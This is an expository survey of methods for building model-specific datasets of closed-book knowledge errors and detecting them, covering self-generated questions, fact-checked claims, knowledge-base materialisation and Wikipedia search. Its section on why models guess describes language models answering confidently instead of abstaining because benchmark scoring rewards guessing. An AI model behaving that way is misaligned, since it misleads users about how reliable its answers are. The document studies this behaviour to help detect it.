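# Finding and flagging what a particular language model gets wrong, using questions generated for that model

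## What knowledge errors are and why they differ between models

A large language model writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it has learned from an enormous collection of existing writing. Part of the content of that writing is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a model can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. Researchers call the facts a model can produce this way its parametric knowledge. They test it with closed-book questions, which the model has to answer without web search or documents. Models get many of these questions wrong, and the wrong answers tend to sound as confident and detailed as the right ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little way to tell which are wrong.

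Different models fail different questions, so several research groups build each error dataset for a single model, called the target model. The dataset contains questions, often generated by the target model itself, along with the model's answers and a label marking each answer right or wrong. The groups use it to build or test a detector, which is any procedure that flags an answer as probably wrong without access to the correct one. They are looking for knowledge errors, which are factually wrong answers to closed-book questions.

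### What counts as a knowledge error

Knowledge errors are one kind of hallucination, which is a more familiar and much broader term. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), applies the term hallucination to content that is false, that contradicts itself, or that a model made up without a reliable basis.

A model that gets the notice period wrong when summarising a contract makes a different kind of mistake from a knowledge error, because the contract contained the right answer. Anyone can find the mistake by comparing the summary with the contract, whereas a closed-book answer comes with no document to check it against. For this reason, Google's factuality benchmark scores answering from a document and answering from memory separately, as "grounding" and "parametric knowledge", according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual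 Accuracy*.

Reasoning slips also differ from knowledge errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives text in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letter by letter, and it wasn't missing any fact about the world. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

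The boundary is harder to draw when a question needs both a fact and a comparison. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question describes a scientist in a paragraph that fits two similar candidates, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. For instance, a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet a model may still answer "Einstein" because that name and that theory so often occur together in its training text. Across 2,925 questions, the error rates of eight model configurations ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models had only the candidates' names to choose from. The researchers also asked the same models about each fact separately, and many of the errors remained even where the model got those facts right. On 500 everyday puzzles that need no obscure facts,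 such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, four models made between 18 and 182 mistakes.

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Asking for one fact per question helps, because the model then doesn't have to compare facts or do arithmetic. But it can still produce a fact under one prompt and miss it under another. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) based their labels on this difference in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*.

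### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, explain why a model answers even when it has no information to base an answer on. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

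The first half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Imagine a sorting task. Half the statements in a pile are true ones from the training text, half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the job is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

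error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often real training text falls there. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. If sorting is no better than a coin flip, the right-hand side comes close to 1, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject is false. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that make sorting easy, but birthdays follow no such patterns.

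For patternless facts they derive a second bound, which depends on how many facts turn up exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: if a sample contains many things seen only once, there are probably many more that it missed altogether. The facts seen once serve as a gauge of the facts never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them. In full, with probability at least 99%,

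error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and N the number of training examples. The third term matters more than it looks. At a million examples it takes about 12 percentage points off the bound; at a billion, about half a point.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the role of δ in the formula. The simulations are good evidence for the mechanism, but they are too small to show how much of a commercial model's error rate it accounts for.

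Neither bound makes wrong answers inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say it does not know. According to the second half of the explanation, models still abstain too rarely because of how they are graded. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should then answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is one point, and more than 75% likely if the penalty is three.

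Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives a little. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also criticize this scoring, and their own benchmark deducts points for wrong guesses.

The effect is clear in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran both models once with the plain question and once with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

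| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, their accuracy is nearly equal, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. They have about the same amount of knowledge and differ mainly in how often they decline to answer. An error dataset means little unless it records the prompt, because one added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from about 900 to about 3,300.

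It is less certain that leaderboards made models this way. The incentive clearly exists, and models do respond to a stated scoring rule. But Kalai and colleagues did not test the causal claim directly by training one model under two scoring rules and comparing the results, so the claim rests on the argument about incentives.

### One dissertation, three wrong titles

On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002). DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005). Meta's Llama-4-Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong, and only ChatGPT gave the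 right university.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues warn against treating this example as a fact that appeared only once in the training data. Publications usually leave many traces, such as home pages, CVs and other people's reference lists, so the seen-once bound predicts few wrong titles. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The example is a very good illustration of confident guessing, but it provides hardly any support for the theory of rare facts.

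This example does show why an error list applies to only one model. The question could go on all three models' lists, but their wrong answers have nothing in common, and a detector works on answers. ChatGPT's invented title is of little use for training a detector to recognize Llama's errors, because Llama may never produce it. On other questions, some models fail and others don't. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and found that some invented facts while others invented none, and Simhi and colleagues found that different models hallucinate on different examples.

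Updating a model also changes which questions it gets wrong. On an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right. Its successor, Fable 5.2, gets 79% right on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The question sets differ, but the new one dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the change of questions cannot explain the rise. A good part of any list of Fable 5.1's errors is therefore out of date for Fable 5.2.

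Publishing an example may also make it outdated. The dissertation's true title is now in the reference list of a much-discussed paper, where later models could easily learn it. The *Nature* version uses a new question, what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer.

### The five steps

Methods for finding and flagging knowledge errors vary greatly in their details, but they follow the same steps: get a question, collect the target model's answers, label them, flag the suspected errors, and score the flags. The example here follows the dissertation through these steps, with Llama-4-Scout as the target model.

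The question could come from a template filled in with names from a list of computer scientists, or the target model could write it. This question is convenient because it has a single short answer that does not change over time.

Next, the researcher asks Llama the question with web search switched off and saves the answer, the exact model version, the prompt and the date. One answer is often not enough, because models generate text partly at random and the same question can produce different answers.

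To label a model's answer, a grader (a person, a fixed rule or another model) compares it with a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct. The best source here is the title page of the thesis, Kalai (2001), *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, Carnegie Mellon report CMU-CS-01-132. Llama's title does not match, so the label is "wrong". However, a page on Microsoft's website lists a thesis with the same report number and abstract under the title *Better Computers for Better People* (Kalai, 2001). A grader relying on that page would mark the true title wrong. A rule that demands an exact match would also mark it wrong if a model wrote "Online" without the hyphen.

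At the flagging step, the detector has no access to the reference answer. The simplest detector repeats the question and flags the answer if the model's replies disagree. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for the same dissertation, which this detector would have flagged. It would miss the error if a model gave the same wrong title every time. Another kind of detector, called a probe, uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes the question and answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict "right" or "wrong" from these activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum plus a constant, with one weight per activation, so a layer with 4,096 activations needs 4,096 weights.

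One dissertation cannot show whether a detector works well, so the last step needs many labelled answers. For example, 20 of 100 answers might be wrong, and the detector might flag 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones.

- The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong: 20 in 100, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong: 15 in 25, or 60%. A detector that flagged everything would score 20%, the same as the base rate.
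- Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: 15 in 20, or 75%.
- AUROC applies to detectors that give each answer a suspicion score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. With 20 wrong and 80 right answers there are 1,600 such pairs; if the wrong answer scores higher in 1,280 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Pure chance gives 0.50.

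Published "hallucination rates" often differ from the base rate a detector would face, which is the share of all questions the model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The model gets 79% right, so it must get about 12% of questions wrong. The site's hallucination rate instead divides wrong answers by everything that was not fully correct, including abstentions, which gives about 57% for the same model. On that measure LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is among the best three at 8%. A model that knows very little can score this low if it declines most of the questions it would get wrong.

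## Having the model write the questions it may fail

A language model can write thousands of questions on any subject at little cost, so the target model is an obvious source for its own error dataset. Self-generated questions come from the target model, and externally generated questions come from another model.

Reference answers are harder to get. Suppose Llama-4-Scout had written both the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation and its answer key. The key might well have contained the same invented title that Llama gave when Kalai and colleagues asked. Llama's answer would then match the key, and the dataset would record a wrong answer as correct. A model that lacks a fact cannot supply the reference answer, so researchers have taken reference answers from training documents, claims that fact-checkers had already judged, evidence they looked up after the model had written something,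 and people.

### Starting from a training document

Meta's developers took it from the text that their model had learned from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "knowledge probing technique" with six steps:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Show the snippet to Llama 3 and prompt it to write a factual question.
3. Ask Llama 3 the question several times, without the snippet.
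4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer against the snippet.
5. Have Llama 3 score how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use in later training.

One model does every job here, but the process is mostly not circular because only step 3 tests the model's memory. If a snippet says that a certain bridge opened in 1931, Llama can write the question by reading the snippet, and can read it again to see that the answer "1928" does not match. Step 5 separates bluffing from hedging. An answer such as "I'm not sure when it opened" contains no wrong date, so it gives no reason to teach the model to refuse.

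The advantage of drawing questions from pretraining data is that the model has been trained on each fact at least once, so a wrong answer shows that this was not enough for it to answer correctly. A fact from another document may never have been in the training data.

The procedure has two weak points. First, a snippet can be wrong, in which case the grader marks a true answer as an error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that pretraining data is not always correct, and Meta's developers also collected a small labelled set on sensitive topics where false statements are common. Second, a question can depend on its snippet. Without the text, a reader can't tell which bridge "In what year did the bridge open?" refers to. Llama would fail that question, and the failure would be wrongly recorded as a gap in its knowledge. Meta's description gives no prompts, counts or error rates, so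 outsiders cannot tell how often either problem occurred.

Outsiders also can't repeat the procedure on most commercial models, because the companies keep their pretraining data private.

### Starting from claims already judged true or false

Fact-checkers have already judged whether thousands of published claims are true. *AutoHall* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2023) used those verdicts to label a model's output without anyone having to read it.

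The target model in this method writes a summary of a reference instead of a question. The first prompt gives it a claim, describes the claim's authenticity as unknown, and requests one reference, summarised in a paragraph. The second prompt gives the same model the claim and the paragraph, and the model judges whether the claim is true or false. A program then compares this verdict with the fact-checkers' label. If the two differ, the paragraph goes into the dataset as a hallucination.

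Cao and colleagues ran this on 2,844 claims: 907 about the climate, 1,009 about health and 928 sentences from Wikipedia. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two sizes of Llama 2, each at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Between 18% and 28% of claims led to a hallucination label. They then added an equal number of paragraphs with correct verdicts, so hallucinations make up half of each finished dataset, about twice the rate the models actually produced. They used these datasets to test a detector that looks for contradictions between repeated references.

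When a company updates its model, anyone can rerun the three steps and have a new dataset the same day, with no new annotation. But every label relies on the inference that if the verdict is wrong, the paragraph must be false.

Sometimes that works well. One claim dated the motorcycle racer Nicky Hayden's death to 19 May 2017, but he died on 22 May. ChatGPT produced a *Guardian* report confirming the 19th, so both the verdict and the paragraph were wrong.

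Another of their examples is less clear. The claim was that 85 children under the age of one had tested positive for COVID-19 in Nueces County, Texas. The figure actually covered children under two, but the county's public health director misstated it, and the county judge and CNN repeated the mistake. ChatGPT cited a local newspaper article with the under-one figure. A local paper could easily have printed what county officials were saying, but the label is "hallucination" whether ChatGPT accurately described a mistaken article or made one up.

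The inference also fails in the other direction, and probably more often. If ChatGPT invents an article in support of a *true* claim, the verdict is correct and the invented article enters the dataset as reliable. Between 62% and 74% of the claims in the three collections are true, so this could happen often.

The hallucination rates measured on the Wikipedia sentences may also reflect models that simply agree with the claims they see. A model that supported every claim would be wrong on exactly those labelled false, which make up 26.1% of the Wikipedia sentences, and the measured rates there run from 25.8% to 28.1%. The climate and health rates are well below the share of false claims, so there the models must have rejected some of them. The Wikipedia labels are a poor fit for the purpose too, because they record whether the evidence supports a sentence, and a sentence without support can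 still be true.

The second prompt can also introduce errors, because the model may misread its own paragraph. Cao and colleagues checked 100 of ChatGPT's verdicts on climate claims by hand and found 92 correct. Only a fifth of the verdicts lead to a hallucination label, so even a few misreadings can produce a large share of those labels. If the 8% error rate applies evenly across all paragraphs, about 62 of the dataset's 185 hallucination labels, or a third, come from ChatGPT misreading a paragraph that pointed to the right verdict. A hundred verdicts is a small sample and the true share could be lower, but anyone who trains a detector on these labels should read a few dozen of the paragraphs first.

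### Collecting false statements during training

Researchers can let the model write freely and look for mistakes afterwards, instead of choosing claims in advance. Atmakuru and Goyal did this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) while training six open models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. They call the resulting question sets HalluSet.

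Their reward depended only on the final answer, but it reinforced the whole chain of reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In their illustration, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and ends with the right answer to the question. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about Mount Everest.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the questions. For questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, it picked three suspect statements from a piece of reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, then searched the web to check each one. The researchers chose one of the false statements at random, and GPT-4.1-mini turned it into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives. For QuALITY, a set of questions about stories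 and articles, the model checked the statements against the original text instead of searching the web. A set cost about $10 to build for QuALITY and $35 for TriviaQA.

The model scores a point on these questions by choosing the *false* option, because they test whether it has picked up its own mistake. Often none of the options is true. Atmakuru and Goyal read 200 of the TriviaQA items and found the correct answer among the alternatives in 39. HalluSet is therefore good for tracking particular errors over time but not useful as an ordinary quiz.

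They measured the change with a memorization score. For a false statement *h* that the model wrote at checkpoint *p* (a saved copy of the model partway through training),

m(h) = average of a(M_j, h) over all checkpoints *j* after *p* − a(M_p, h)

where a(M_j, h) is 1 if checkpoint *j* picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. On average the models picked rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For false statements from questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, the rise was 0.17 points. The gap between those two figures makes a convincing case that the reward caused the change.

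Retracting a statement made almost no difference, with scores for retracted and unretracted statements within 0.18 points of each other in all six models. The models also abstained less after the reward, choosing "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it replaced one of the alternatives. A second round of training did not remove the errors. A common safeguard that keeps a model close to its starting point lowered the score by only half a point.

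The training method may explain why the effect was strongest on the hardest questions. It scores each output by taking its reward, subtracting the average for all outputs to the same question, and dividing by their spread. If only one output in eight is right, it scores about 2.6, but if seven are right, each scores about 0.4. A higher score means that training reinforces the whole output more strongly, including any false statements in it.

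A rise of five points is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, even though the final answers were right. Training on factual questions can therefore give a model errors that it did not have when its error dataset was made.

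### Writing out everything a model will assert

Someone other than the target model picks the subject of a snippet, a claim or a trivia question. In GPTKB, a project centred on the Technical University of Dresden, the model supplies the subjects. The name refers to a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts) drawn entirely from a GPT model's memory.

The method first appeared in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). A prompt names one starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks for three-part facts about him, such as (Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett). The model then identifies which answers name particular people, places or things. Each of these becomes the subject of a new prompt, and the process repeats. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first run, with GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours, cost $3,500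 and produced 101 million facts about 2.9 million subjects. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a run of similar size with GPT-4.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is smaller, at 38.4 million facts, but separates different things that share a name. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) makes the method available for any model and topic.

Each of these facts turns easily into a closed-book question with the model's answer attached, such as "Where was Vannevar Bush born?" with the answer "Everett". The answer may be wrong, because *GPTKB Studio* deliberately includes false facts as a record of what the model asserts and leaves the checking to outside evidence. The record is also incomplete, since a different prompt might bring out facts that this one missed.

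In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles instead of three-part facts, and checked a sample of the articles. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek-V3 model wrote 120,000 each. The model proposes section headings, then writes the article with links in it, and the links supply the next subjects. Removing generic links such as "engineer" and merging duplicates reduced GPT-5-mini's 70 million links to about a million new subjects. The whole project cost about $3,500 in fees to OpenAI and other providers.

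To check an article, GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, breaks it into as many as ten separate claims. A program fetches evidence using only the name of the subject, so that nothing in the article can steer the search. GPT-4.1-nano then decides whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undecided. The results for GPT-5-mini were:

| Articles | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
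|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The evidence came from Wikipedia, except in the last row, where it came from a list of trusted websites. The first row covers only ten articles.

The data do not support Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that GPT-5-mini asserts no more falsehoods on obscure subjects and that there is simply too little evidence to check its claims. Under the grading rules, a claim counts as contradicted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. This rule catches a wrong founding date but rarely an invented prize or colleague, because sources don't discuss things that don't exist. Inventions, the kind of error one would most expect on obscure subjects,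 therefore usually end up as "undecided". In the random sample, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%.

The evidence on whether the undecided claims are true is mixed. In the demonstration paper *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) give the example of an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Checking against Wikipedia left six of the article's ten claims undecided, and the trusted websites then supported five of those six, so a good part of the undecided material is probably true. But the same GPT-5-mini wrongly answered 20.8% of the plain SimpleQA questions, where it could not choose the subject. *LLMPEDIA* describes the undecided claims more cautiously than the first paper does, as either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination, and warns that some of the subjects may not exist.

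This method collects errors slowly. The random sample included 567 subjects with a Wikipedia article, which gives at most 5,670 claims, and about 70 of those claims were contradicted. A human checker also disagreed with "contradicted" more often than with any other verdict.

The method's main strength is finding subjects. Of 1,000 randomly chosen GPT-5-mini articles, 433 were about something that Wikipedia does not cover, and a benchmark writer would have thought of few of them. Models also differ in which subjects they bring up, as well as in what they get wrong. Although all three models started from Vannevar Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections. The starting subject matters much less. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* found that changing it altered the outcome about as little as repeating the same run.

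### Starting from failures that people have found

People can also supply the correct answers themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, began with 189 questions that GPT-4 had failed, collected online and from earlier studies. They showed GPT-4 the questions, its answers and the correct ones, and prompted it to describe what the failures had in common. GPT-4 identified 14 patterns.

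Chen and colleagues then tested the patterns. GPT-4 wrote 40 new questions for each pattern, ten in each of four subject areas, and answered them. People noted which answers were wrong and why, and GPT-4 rewrote the pattern using their comments. After two rounds, the researchers dropped every pattern for which GPT-4 answered more than half of the new questions correctly, which left eight.

They then combined the eight patterns with 30 random Wikipedia titles and had GPT-4 write ten questions for each pair, 2,400 in all. The titles added variety, since GPT-4 wrote very similar questions when it wasn't given a subject. The researchers removed 565 questions that strayed from the pattern or had no single answer. Four annotators wrote reference answers for the other 1,835, with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 answered 44.96% of them correctly.

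| Pattern | Questions | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that something exists | 179 | 67.6% |
| Bias towards popular information | 221 | 65.6% |
| Complex counting or identification | 232 | 22.4% |
| Logical reasoning and paradoxes | 229 | 68.1% |
| Complex sentence structure | 256 | 57.4% |
| Recursive and unusual patterns | 230 | 41.7% |
| Confusion about times and events | 217 | 38.3% |
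| Manipulating text | 271 | 9.2% |

Most of these failures have nothing to do with missing facts. One question quotes a sentence about the baseball player Joey Votto and asks how many of its words have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". A model could know everything about Votto and still get this wrong. Judging by their names, only three patterns depend mainly on facts: assumed existence, popular information, and times and events. They account for about 270 of GPT-4's roughly 1,010 wrong answers, so although the method finds weaknesses very efficiently, only about a quarter of what it found here would belong in a dataset of knowledge errors. Seeds that each ask for a single fact would probably raise that share.

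The questions were also hard for models other than GPT-4, whose failures had started the process. With GPT-4 as grader, Claude 3 Sonnet got 24.5% right and Llama-3-70B 23.3%, against 47.6% for GPT-4. The patterns seem to capture what was hard for language models in general in 2024, so a self-generated dataset isn't necessarily specific to the model that generated it.

The "assumed existence" pattern contains questions about things that aren't real. Whoever invents a thing knows that it doesn't exist, so the reference answer is known without further work. *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024) used language models to write a dataset of questions about hypothetical terms. The models tested scored between 3% and 11%, and the automatic graders were wrong 6% of the time. These failures show how readily a model accepts a false premise, not which real facts it lacks, so they belong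 in a separate part of an error dataset.

### When the question itself is wrong

All of these methods need questions that make sense, and models do not always write them. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on 3,443 question-answer pairs. They gave each model an answer and asked it to write a one-sentence question whose only possible answer was the one given. Then they had the model answer its own question without showing it the original answer.

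Given the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote the question "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" and then correctly answered 77. Given the answer "127 countries", Claude 3 Opus wrote a question about how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and then correctly answered 188. Opus correctly answered its own invalid question in 33% of cases.

A pipeline that stores the intended answer as the reference answer would mark 77 as wrong and keep 488 as correct, so the dataset would contain a "knowledge error" on a question that the model got right. Answering the question again, as Balepur and colleagues did, reveals the mismatch but not which answer is right.

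Models have trouble writing accurate questions mostly when the answer is a number. With plain numbers, some models were more than 80 percentage points less accurate at writing a question than at answering one. With names and other text, writing was slightly more accurate than answering in 31 of 32 comparisons. Balepur and colleagues therefore advise dataset builders to write the questions by hand if the answers are numbers, and to supply the answers by hand and let a model write the questions if the answers are text. The second method is an easy way to base questions on verified answers. Dataset builders can start from a list of names that someone has checked, have the model write a question for each, and later ask the questions without the names.

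Some of the questions had no answer. Balepur and colleagues read 30 questions from each model whose intended answer was a number from a trivia text, such as a date or a quantity. Nearly 60% of GPT-4's failed questions of this kind were unanswerable. One was about how many people had attended "the annual community festival last year", without saying which festival. Opus wrote a question about how old the tortoise Jonathan was when he died in 2022, but Jonathan was still alive. Llama-3-70B also produced 379 duplicate questions for 900 different numbers.

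The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024. Current models probably no longer make mistakes with eight prime numbers, but better arithmetic does not prevent a model from writing a question about a festival without naming it. A person or another model has to check that each question can be understood on its own before a wrong answer counts as a knowledge error.

A model that could predict which questions it will fail would save effort. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, tested how stable such predictions are. They prompted each of five models to write tasks it could do and tasks it could not do for a stated reason, such as missing context or an event after its training data ends. They later gave each model 400 tasks of each kind, and it could decline any of them, again with a reason.

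The second judgement agreed with the first on at most 80% of tasks, a rate GPT-4o and Mistral Large each reached with one of the two prompts tried. GPT-4o mini did worst, at 70%. (The paper's abstract says models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", but its results show disagreement on only 20% to 30% of tasks.) Even agreement doesn't show that a model judged correctly, because Kale and Nadadur measured only whether it gave the same verdict twice, and both verdicts could be wrong.

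The tasks about time come closest to knowledge errors, because they include events later than the training data. Mistral Large declined 88% of the time-related tasks it had written as impossible, for the same reason it gave when writing them. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for only 24%, and either attempted the others or gave a different reason for declining. The questions a model expects to fail are therefore only candidates, and the researcher still has to ask each one and grade the answer.

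## Searching a knowledge source for the questions a model fails

An encyclopedia contains millions of facts that can be turned into questions with reference answers, but choosing which facts to ask about is difficult. To narrow the choice, several groups draw questions from Wikipedia or a similar source, record which ones the target model misses, and then look for more questions like those.

### Why random questions are inefficient

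Suppose a model gets 3% of questions from an encyclopedia wrong. Collecting 1,000 errors then takes about 33,000 random questions. Saeed and Razniewski found that 1.2% of claims in their random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles were contradicted. At that error rate, it takes about 83,000 questions. If a search can raise the share of wrong answers to 40%, 2,500 questions are enough.

A figure of 3% is realistic for facts that a strong model lacks altogether. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in the paper's benchmark, so 20 to 50 of every 1,000 random facts of that kind would be missing. Wrong answers are more common than that, because models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. This happens most with obscure facts and with questions that reverse a fact, such as asking who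 a woman's son is instead of who the man's mother is.

### Searching by topic

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to search for difficult topics within a broad field such as history. GPT-4 proposes five topics at a time, for example "important events in World War II". For each topic, a program fetches relevant Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 uses them to write 50 questions with answers. The target model answers the questions without the articles. GPT-4 then uses the target model's accuracy on each topic so far to propose five more that should be harder. After eight rounds, the program picks the topic with the best overall score. A topic scores higher if it is difficult, if the gaps between models are large, and if it ranks models differently from existing tests. A run costs about $15.

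The feedback made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 proposed difficult topics without seeing any results, the best model tested got 25.7% of history questions wrong, 20.6% in economics and 14.4% in science. With feedback, these rates rose to 44.0%, 32.1% and 47.5%. Some topics were hard only for particular models. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. The much smaller OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second.

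Human checkers found that about 5% of the reference answers were wrong overall, and 6.7% of those in history. That is tolerable if the model misses 44% of the questions, since wrong references then account for at most about 15% of the recorded errors. If the model misses only 3%, the same rate of wrong references would produce more false errors than real ones. Wrong references can also mislead the search, because a topic with bad reference answers looks the same as a topic the model is bad at.

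### Searching by paragraph

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched individual paragraphs instead of topics. They call their method stochastic error ascent, or SEA. Their copy of the English Wikipedia has 7.1 million pages and 28.8 million paragraphs. They use 25 questions per paragraph, so testing GPT-4o on all of it would take 720 million questions and, at the prices they paid, about $1.5 million. SEA instead works within a budget of 20,000 questions, enough for 800 paragraphs:

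1. Pick 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and reword them, to make 25 per paragraph.
3. Put the questions to the target model without the paragraphs. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. Look for pages whose summaries resemble the source errors.
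5. Within those pages, find the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, and pick 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random as the next batch.
6. Stop using source errors that have led to paragraphs the model handles well.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The program measures similarity with a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Searching pages before paragraphs saves work, because the program can embed 7.1 million summaries in advance and then embed paragraphs only from the pages it retrieves.

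The pruning in step 6 relies on a record of which paragraph led to which. For a source error *p*, the program calculates

π(p) = average error rate over all paragraphs that the search reached from *p*

and drops *p* if π(p) is below 0.5. Suppose the model misses 15 of 25 questions about a sculptor's exhibitions. The search then finds two similar paragraphs, on which the model misses 8 and 10. The average is 36%, so the sculptor's paragraph no longer guides the search, although its errors stay in the dataset.

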